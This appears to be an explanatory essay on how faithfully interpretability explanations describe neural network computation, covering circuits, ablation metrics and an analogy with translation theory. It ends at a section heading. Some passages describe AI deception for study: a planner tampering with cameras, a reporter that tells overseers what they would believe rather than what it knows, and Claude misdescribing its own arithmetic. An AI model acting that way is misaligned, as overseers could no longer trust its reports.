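# What a faithful explanation of a neural network's computation should preserve

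## What is a mechanistic explanation of a neural network?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes the internal steps by which the network produces its outputs. A description of behaviour covers only what the network outputs for a given input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for mechanistic explanations, and most of its current work concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the field exists because people design the training procedure, and so specify how a model learns, but do not specify what it learns. Nobody wrote the program that a trained network runs, so anyone who wants to know it has to discover it.

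A mechanistic explanation can seem right and still be wrong. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it correctly describes what happens inside the network, though they use the word in more than one sense.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small downloadable model from Google, gives "Austin" a probability of about 0.3 after the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model produces longer answers by repeating this step, with each chosen token added to the text before the next prediction.

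The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B). The list at any one layer and position is called an activation. Each layer has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the Dallas sentence, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "is", which has nothing to do with Texas. Only attention heads can bring what earlier layers computed at "Dallas" and "capital" to that position.

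The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. In the standard design, it multiplies the list by a matrix of learned numbers to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (originally one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the network's neurons.

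Neither part replaces the list it works on. Each adds its result to it, so a running total, the residual stream, goes from the first layer to the last. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write this as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. It follows that the stream at any depth equals the original token lists plus everything that attention heads and MLPs have added so far. This makes the design convenient for analysis, because a researcher can take out one contribution and watch what happens to the rest. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token it has, and the scores into probabilities.

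Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who has the model can compute every number in it exactly, repeat the run, and change any value at will. They compare this to a physicist being able to see and move every particle in the universe. Yet the numbers do not explain why the answer is Austin. A printout of the residual stream for the Dallas sentence would contain hundreds of thousands of unlabelled values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the physical workings of a machine and the algorithm it follows. We know essentially everything about a neural network's workings, which are matrix multiplications, but we do not know the algorithm.

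### Features and circuits

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to label even though they seem like the natural unit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe such neurons as typical in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The usual proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite recent work that found MLP neurons easier to interpret than superposition would suggest.

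Most researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers take to stand for one concept. One example might be a direction along which the activation is large whenever the text is in French. "Direction" has its geometrical sense here: an activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and the further the point lies along a given direction, the more active the feature. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

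$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with $\phi_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the present input. The approximation holds well for some concepts and badly for others.

To find such directions, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. People or other language models then label each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a label may describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use that feature. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change something in the network and observe the effect.

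A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose carries out one task. The features for Dallas, for Texas and for Austin, and the links between them, would make up a circuit for the question about the capital.

Two kinds of experiment are common in tests of features and circuits. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the network to see what changes. For instance, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) set the features for the relevant state to zero in questions like the Dallas one, and the probability of the correct capital fell. An interchange intervention means setting part of the network to the value it would have had on another input, then observing the output. One could run the model on a question about Oakland, copy the part that represents the state into a run on the question about Dallas, and see whether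 the answer becomes Sacramento.

### The Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did something very close to this. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time, to complete the Dallas sentence, and it answered "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data, and a correct answer doesn't show which.

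Lindsey and colleagues traced which features contributed to which in a replacement model (a more readable model trained to imitate parts of the original), then grouped the features by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthen a group that pushes the output towards the name of a capital. Both the Texas group and the capital-name group strengthen features that push the output towards "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that does not pass through the Texas features.

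This graph describes the imitation, so the team tested it on Claude itself, first by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Similarly, in a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting models' features, interrupting the "capital" step changes the answer to "Texas".

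The team then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California where Texas had been. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is not strictly an interchange intervention, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying their values from the Oakland run. They had to activate the features more strongly when the substitute was not a US state.

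The result counts against pure memorisation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this alternative, in which a model could simply output "Austin" without connecting Dallas to Texas. Such a model would have no representation of Texas to exchange, and no reason to output "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard the test as the best standard available because the explanation could have failed it, since the prediction came from the graph and the answer came from the original model. They caution that the features the team manipulated still belong to the replacement model. Because of the shortcut, the experiment also shows only that Texas contributes to the answer, not that the whole answer depends on it.

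One sentence in one model would be weak evidence. Patel and colleagues built 100 questions of the same form for Gemma-2-2B. The middle step was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. An automated procedure found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the questions. As expected, doubling the strength of that group made the correct answer more probable.

Birardi and Paulo repeated the substitution in the same model, over all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. The answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random features from the same layers, and 4.2% when they chose features for their influence without regard to meaning. They counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features worked, and they searched for a suitable strength when the first one failed.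 The controls had a comparable search for strength, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But some of the successful combinations include features for the target capital itself, and strengthening the features for Sacramento directly promotes the answer "Sacramento". The experiment is therefore better evidence that the feature labels are right than that the model goes through the state to reach the capital.

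### Faithful and merely plausible

The two-step account of the Dallas sentence was convincing before anyone tested it because it describes what a person with an atlas would do. But a plausible account is not necessarily faithful to the network's computation.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to popularize the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, for which it cites earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Herman. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because a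 less convincing one would at least have made the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring an explanation's faithfulness by whether it seems right to people or helps them. If people could tell by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. To show that a false explanation can still help, they imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model's decision. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with it because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight is false.

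They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find somewhere it departs from the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the existing tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

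A model's account of its own reasoning is often plausible and easy to mistake for a mechanistic explanation. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is asked how it added 36 and 59, and it describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Its internal features indicate instead that one path estimates the sum while another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The model's account is itself an output that needs explaining. Separate tools, such as a natural language autoencoder that turns activations into text and back, can also produce fluent descriptions of a model's internals, but their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

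### The same outputs and the same steps

Even among researchers who distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, "faithful" has two meanings. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps correspond to the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second kind "explanatory faithfulness". They define an explanation $E$ of a model $M$ as faithful over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that the intermediate states $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ closely match the model's activations $x_i$ on those inputs.

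The Dallas sentence shows that an explanation can match a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. Suppose someone explains Claude's answers with a table that lists, for every city in the United States, the state capital that Claude names when asked. The table reproduces all of Claude's answers about those cities, including the mistakes, so its behavioural faithfulness on these questions is perfect. But it maps Dallas directly to Austin, without Texas as an intermediate step, so it gives no reason to expect that exchanging Texas for California inside the model would produce Sacramento. The two-step account, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, does give a reason. Both explanations fit the answers to the original questions, so it took an intervention inside the model to distinguish them.

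*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with sorting, a standard example from computer science. Many algorithms can sort a list, and they all return the same sorted list. Olah adds that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. A definition that compares intermediate states relies on much the same intuition.

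This definition is hard to apply. "First Texas, then Austin" contains no numbers to compare with an activation, so somebody has to decide which numbers in the network represent Texas. The steps of a computation also don't have to match the network's layers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which adopts the definition, notes that the same computation can often be spread over several layers or squeezed into fewer. It also stresses that faithfulness holds only relative to some range of inputs and may be approximate.

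The explanation of the Dallas sentence is approximate. For this prompt, the Gemma-2-2B graph that Birardi and Paulo started from has 1,182 features. The version that people annotated by hand on Neuronpedia keeps 21 of them, in five named groups, and about 30% of the influence from the input words to the output passes through those groups. The sentence "the model first represents Texas and then produces Austin" keeps even less. An explanation has to leave something out for a person to be able to read it, so anyone who puts a computation into words or into a simpler model has to decide what must be preserved.

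## Should an explanation keep the original's form or its effect?

Translators face a similar decision, since no two languages match in their words or in how they arrange them. The American linguist Eugene Nida (1914–2011) organised Bible translations and trained translators, often for cultures far removed from the ancient Mediterranean. In *Principles of Correspondence*, a chapter of *Toward a Science of Translating*, Nida (1964) distinguished translations that keep the original's form from those that keep its effect.

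### Formal and dynamic equivalence

Formal equivalence means following the original's structure and wording as closely as possible. The translator renders poetry as poetry, nouns as nouns and each sentence as one sentence, and tries to translate a given word the same way each time. This consistency helps, for instance, readers of Plato who want to see how he uses his key terms. The translator also renders idioms literally. The result usually needs notes, because parts of it make sense only to someone who knows the original culture.

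Translators who use dynamic equivalence try to produce the same effect on new readers as the original had on its first readers. Nida defines it more briefly as the "closest natural equivalent" to the original message. If people have never seen snow and compare anything very white to egret feathers, the translator writes "white as egret feathers" where the Bible has "white as snow".

Nida's most notorious example is Romans 16:16, where Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss and probably adds a footnote explaining that this was a customary greeting in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips's modern English version has "give one another a hearty handshake all around". A reader of Phillips understands at once that the greeting is friendly, but can't tell from the translation that early Christians greeted each other with a kiss.

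Nida treated the two kinds as ends of a scale and accepted translations at many points along it. He noted that linguists studying a foreign text almost always want a close literal version, but he still thought readers' responses should count in judging any translation. In *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, a later part of the same book, Nida (1964) names three criteria: how much readers take in for the effort they make, how well they grasp the original's intent, and how equivalent their response is. He adds that "accuracy" has no meaning apart from what the intended readers understand, so the same translation can be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another.

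Nida and Charles Taber turned this into a working method in *The Theory and Practice of Translation* (1969). Munday's *Introducing Translation Studies* (2016) describes how the translator first reduces the original to simple underlying statements, so that "will of God" becomes "God wills", then carries these over into the other language and rebuilds them in a suitable style. Mossop's *Positioning Readers* quotes Nida and Taber's advice for languages without a literary tradition, which was to give priority to non-Christian readers over Christians, people aged 25 to 30 over the old and the young, and in some places women over men. They compared testing a translation on its readers to market research, though Mossop finds that Nida reported no systematic research of this kind.

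Jan de Waard and Nida later replaced the term "dynamic equivalence" with "functional equivalence". In the preface to *From One Language to Another* (1986), they complained that people had taken the older term to mean anything with special impact or appeal, and that some Bible translators had seriously violated the principle as a result. They hoped the new term would direct attention to what a text does in communication.

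### Can anyone measure an equal effect?

Critics soon asked on whom the effect should be measured, and how a text could have the same effect in two cultures and two periods. Munday attributes this objection to Raymond van den Broeck and Robert Larose, who both considered equivalent effect impossible. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, adds that researchers tried to measure the effect by having people read translations aloud or rate them. These tests failed to capture anything as complex as a translation's quality. They also largely ignored the original, so they could not establish that the text was a translation of it.

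Nida's own claims show how easy it is to guess wrong about readers. He wrote that the Jívaro people of Ecuador would not understand Paul's remark that long hair dishonours a man, because Jívaro men generally wear their hair long and the women cut theirs fairly short. Bible Research, a website about Bible translation, cites accounts by people who knew the Jívaro and said the women wore their hair long too.

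The same website quotes a much older objection from Matthew Arnold, the Victorian poet and critic. In *On Translating Homer*, he pointed out that nobody can know how the *Iliad* affected the ancient Greeks. He advised the translator to ask scholars who know Greek and have a feeling for poetry whether the translation affects them as the original does. This partly answers the objection, because one living person can experience both effects and compare them. But most translations are not meant for such scholars. Nida proposed a similar judge, a "bilingual and bicultural person" who could say that a good dynamic translation puts things just as "we" would.

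Nida asked only for a substantially similar response, and said the degree of similarity would depend on the distance between the cultures. Munday defends him on practical grounds, because Nida was training translators to work in very different cultures and gave them a systematic procedure that took readers into account. The objection therefore shows that equal effect can't be measured exactly, but not that translators can ignore their readers. A translation that readers misunderstand has failed in some way, even if nobody can measure the failure.

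Another complaint is that the two poles mix separate questions. Phillips changed the custom as well as the wording, but a translator can use natural language without replacing foreign customs. For example, "kiss each other in greeting, as believers do" is natural English and keeps the kiss. *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) lists the legitimacy of cultural adaptation among the points that Nida's theory leaves fuzzy. Naturalness and equal effect can also conflict. Munday gives an example from Qian Hu, in which the closest Chinese words for "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" all contain the character *wù*, meaning "object". A translator who uses the natural word each time links the four in a way the English does not.

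Nida conceded much of this. He wrote that there is no strict either/or in practice and that the two terms mainly describe what a translator attends to first. If so, we still have to ask about wording, customs and response separately.

### What a fluent version hides

Lawrence Venuti, a translation theorist and the editor of *The Translation Studies Reader* (2012), objects to fluency in translation. He uses the term domestication for bringing a foreign text into line with the readers' culture. If the result reads smoothly, readers forget that it was translated and do not notice what was lost. Foreignization keeps some of the strangeness so that readers notice the difference. For Venuti this is partly a question of power, since the receiving culture remakes the text. Munday reports a similar charge against Nida from Edwin Gentzler, who holds that dynamic equivalence serves to convert people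 to Protestant Christianity, whatever their culture.

House replies that studying how ideology distorts translations does not give a way to tell a translation from any other text loosely based on the original. Nida warned that translations that go too far towards the reader may be more dangerous than overly literal ones, particularly when the translator is good at hiding a slant. But he thought excessive literalness was the more ruinous mistake, because hardly anyone will use the result.

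The novelist Vladimir Nabokov (1955) defended literal translation without reservation in *Problems of Translation*. He was furious at reviewers who praise a translation for reading smoothly when they cannot read the original. He was translating *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in rhymed verse, and had concluded that nobody could translate it accurately in rhyme. He wrote that a translator's only duty is to reproduce the whole text exactly, and that anything else is an imitation, an adaptation or a parody. He knew that a literal translation would lose the poem's music, but what remained could be "dissected and mounted" for study.

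Notes would supply the rest, and Nabokov wanted "footnotes reaching up like skyscrapers". In one stanza, Pushkin lists the pleasures of a country summer, including what Nabokov translates as the "young and fresh kiss" of a white-skinned, dark-eyed girl. The Russian closely follows a line by the French poet André Chénier, and Nabokov believes that Pushkin borrowed it to disguise an affair of his own. No English wording could convey that, so a note has to explain it. In the essay, first published in *Partisan Review* (1955), Nabokov also points out that Oliver Elton's rhymed version has the man give the kiss and makes the girl a blonde.

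When Nabokov's translation of *Onegin* came out, the critic Edmund Wilson called its language "bald and awkward" in *The New York Review of Books*. Walter Arndt, who had published a rhymed version, had predicted in the same magazine that Nabokov would supply plenty of accurate information and no idea of the poetry. Losing the poetry is serious when translating a poem, but it matters much less when explaining a neural network, because people don't read activations for their beauty.

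### From texts to computations

None of these writers had neural networks in mind, so applying their terms requires an analogy. In this analogy, the network's computation is the original text, and the human-readable account, such as "first Texas, then Austin", is the translation. The translator is the method that produces the account, together with the researchers who group and label the features.

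An explanation keeps the network's form if its parts and steps correspond to parts and steps of the network. This property is called mechanistic faithfulness. A full graph of labeled features for the Dallas sentence resembles the word-by-word translations that linguists use, in that it is close to the original but hard to read.

Keeping the effect could mean two things. One is that the explanation, used as a set of instructions, gives the same outputs as the network, which is behavioural faithfulness. The other is that the explanation leads readers to expect the same things of the network as someone who could follow the computation itself. For instance, they would expect that replacing the network's internal representation of Texas with that of California would change its answer to Sacramento.

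An explanation can have one of these effects without the other. The table of Claude's answers for every city gives the right outputs but not the right expectations. Someone who reads "first Texas, then Austin" might correctly predict the result of the exchange and still be unable to reproduce the model's answers about obscure towns.

Plausibility is also an effect on the reader, but not an *equivalent* one, because nobody has compared it with anything in the network. De Waard and Nida's complaint about translators who settled for impact applies here. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the school method, but this did not match its internal features. Like Phillips's "hearty handshake", Claude's account replaces something foreign with something familiar. Phillips's readers still greet each other as Paul wanted, but someone who believes Claude's account will look for a carried digit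 that isn't there and may expect the wrong kind of mistakes.

The comparison with translation has limits that affect the tests. A computation has no author who meant something by it and no original readers, so there is no intent or response for Nida's criteria to refer to. The person who "could follow the computation itself" is also imaginary. Later layers use what earlier layers produce, but they are not an audience whose understanding a human reader could share.

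It is also hard to find a judge. Arnold could send a translator to the Provost of Eton, who knew both languages, but no one reads activations fluently enough to confirm that a description matches them. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even with human languages, conflicting translations might fit all the evidence.

Researchers can change a network and run it again, whereas a translator of the *Iliad* can't alter a line and watch an ancient audience respond. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California and checked what it answered. Interventions like this provide some of the checking that bilingual readers provide for translations. They can show that an explanation is wrong even when everyone who reads it finds it natural.

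### Translating messages between machines

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) applied the idea of translation to neural networks in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied pairs of networks that learn to cooperate in a game by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same area without colliding. The numbers might encode a car's exact position or only signal when it enters an intersection, and nobody can tell which by looking at them. The researchers called this code "neuralese" and set out to translate it into short English messages.

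A conventional translation system learns from texts that exist in both languages. Neuralese has no such texts and no bilingual speakers. Andreas and colleagues instead counted two messages as having the same meaning if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let $\beta(z, x_b)$ be the probabilities that a listener who observes $x_b$ should assign to the speaker's possible situations after receiving message $z$. The mismatch between a message $z$ and a proposed translation $z'$ is

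$$q(z,z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\mid z,z'\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The average runs over situations in which speakers would use the messages. The best translation is the English message with the lowest $q$.

The team chose to match listeners' beliefs rather than their actions because a translator who aims for the right action might have to "lie". In their example, a speaker sees one of three shapes, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to its size. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as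 "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but the listener may then pull the wrong lever. Translating it as "few" guarantees the right lever but gives the listener a completely false belief about the shape.

Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted users to form true beliefs about how the systems work, as well as to help people and machines cooperate. If cooperation were the only aim, translating for action would be reasonable. They proved that, in a simplified family of games with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who acts sensibly on a translated message loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward if the mismatch is at most $D$. With $D = 0.02$, the loss is at most 0.2. The bound is uninformative when the match is poor. If the three shapes are equally likely, translating "hexagon" as "many" gives $D \approx 0.69$, and the bound exceeds the maximum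 reward of 1.

The method worked well in simple games where one player has to identify a colour or a picture of a bird. With colours, a listener given translated neuralese did slightly better than one given human messages. The driving game was much harder. The team tested whether a listener could tell from a message which of two situations the speaker was in, using a statistical model of a human listener that agreed with real people 77% of the time. This simulated listener was right 57% of the time with translated neuralese, which was only slightly better than with random translations (50%) and well below its result with messages written by people (77%).

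Neuralese fits Nida's scheme better than most of what happens inside a network because a message has a receiver. But while the translation method can show what a network communicates, it doesn't show how the network computed the message. The method compares beliefs about the speaker's situation, such as where a car is, so two networks that computed the same message in different ways would get the same translation.

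### The direct translator and the human simulator

The choice between reporting what a machine represents and saying what readers will accept is more pressing when people train the translator on their own judgments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model's activations could then represent that things have gone badly wrong even though the footage looks fine.

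The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. The developers train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for situations they can understand. The developers hope the reporter becomes a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms. It might instead become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

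The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, because people understood what had happened in every example. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, as a person watching the screen would. According to the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the main difficulty is working out how an AI's picture of the world corresponds to a person's.

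One type of proposal submitted when the center later offered prizes for solutions was to reward reporters for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a plain human simulator looks only at the footage. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible from the footage. Its answers would vary without reporting what the predictor represents. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the internal state, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating, so training could still favour it.

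The vault is imaginary and the argument is about what training might produce, but it shows a real weakness in judging explanations by readers' approval. A human simulator is the extreme case of domestication, because it tells people only what they would have believed anyway. Arnold told translators not to rely on the ordinary English reader for much the same reason, since that reader can't compare the translation with the Greek. As with neuralese, a direct translator would report what the predictor represents about the world, without having to describe the steps of the prediction.

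### Words for concepts that people lack

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world differently. They compare the resulting difficulty to that of translating the Dutch *gezelligheid* or the Korean *jeong* into English, which may have no suitable word. They propose that researchers invent new words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

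Part of Hewitt and colleagues' case concerns bias, since a familiar label may make a feature seem closer to a human concept than it is. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept "sentiment$_M$", with the M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover. Nida had a similar worry about closely related languages, where "false friends" such as English *demand* and French *demander* look equivalent but often aren't.

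The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe work by Schut and others, who extracted concepts that human players did not have from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters were unusually well prepared to learn them, and Hewitt and colleagues consider this important because a new word is useful only for something just beyond what the learner already understands.

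Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use. They ask the reader to imagine discussing houses without the word "house", or forming "houseboat" and "courthouse" without it. This is a good argument for new words, but it shows only that they are very convenient, while the paper's title implies that they are strictly necessary. Another option would be Nabokov's method of using a rough existing word in the text and explaining the differences in a note.

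Hewitt and colleagues think the gap will widen as models improve, not close as others expect, because a system that surpasses people in some field is likely to use concepts people have not yet formed. They also reject the idea that a complete map of a network's circuits would be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works as a whole.

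The researchers add a word by giving the model a new vocabulary entry and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In their first tests, one word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. One model had learned a word from examples of incorrect answers, and it described the word as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

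They checked such a description by putting it into a prompt and measuring whether it controlled the model's behaviour as the new word was supposed to. This is close to a test of equivalent effect, and it avoids Arnold's difficulty because the same model reads both versions and can be tested as often as necessary. But some of the descriptions contained what the team call "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that cause similar behaviour in the model. A description made of these could pass the test and still give a human reader no idea what the new word does.

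## Is it enough to reproduce the network's outputs?

Behavioural faithfulness is the easiest kind to measure, because anyone who has the network can compute its outputs. In papers about circuits, "faithfulness" usually means this kind. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and can't run on its own, so researchers run the whole network with everything outside the circuit disabled and check whether the outputs change.

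### How the test works

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates the procedure with verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should prefer "are" to "is". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. The researchers run the model on a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", and record its activations. Then they run it on the original sentence, but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as it does without these replacements, the circuit is faithful on this task. Hanna and colleagues think faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the full model.

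To compare circuits across tasks, researchers normalise the result:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ is the metric for the full network, $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with everything ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full network favours the right answer by 4.0, the fully ablated network by 0.5, and the circuit by 3.3. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what full ablation took away. The subtraction matters. If the fully ablated network already favoured the right answer by 3.0, the same circuit would score only 0.3.

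### The indirect object circuit

Much of this procedure comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Across 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

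Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output. With several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads, each included only at particular positions in the sentence. These pairings of head and position make up 1.1% of all those possible.

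To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The 87% is a plain ratio, without the subtraction in the formula above. The team also left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first. So the circuit's 26 heads are almost enough for the task, but only with the MLPs running.

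### What to put in place of the missing parts

Wang and colleagues had to choose what the disabled heads would output. The simplest option is zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, but the team found that it gave noisy results. Later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output even when that output carries no information about the current sentence.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs, as Wang and colleagues did. This removes information that varies across those inputs but keeps what they share. In the sentences about Mary and John, it removes the information about which name a head was passing on, but keeps the information that the head was passing on a name. Resampling ablation instead uses the component's output on one other input, so it amounts to an interchange intervention on everything outside the circuit.

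Researchers must also decide whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component, such as an attention head, and ablating it changes what every later component receives from it. An edge is the connection between two components, and ablating it changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices in measuring faithfulness. They then retested the indirect object circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Scores also fell when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence instead of sparing the positions the circuit specifies. The version closest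 to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, which ablated edges and distinguished between positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The order of averaging also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each sentence and then averaged, which gave substantially higher figures. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal and the denominator is close to zero. Many ordinary sentences also scored far from the average, so the circuit matched the model overall but not sentence by sentence.

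Some of this sensitivity has a good explanation. Miller and colleagues also tested tiny networks that a program had built to carry out a known algorithm. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection can be left out of the circuit under resampling, which preserves this information, but not under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both circuits are valid, because one explains the task given the positions and the other also covers how the network works out the positions. When the team used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, three automatic circuit-finding methods recovered it perfectly. Earlier researchers had penalized the same methods for missing connections that are needed only under zero ablation.

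The claim that a circuit has the same effect as the network is incomplete until someone specifies the inputs, the metric and the ablation. Nida's critics raised a similar problem about translation when they asked on whom an equal effect should be measured, though none of these papers mentions translation. Unlike Nida, researchers can specify the inputs, metric and ablation exactly and repeat the test with different ones.

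### How a circuit can beat the whole network

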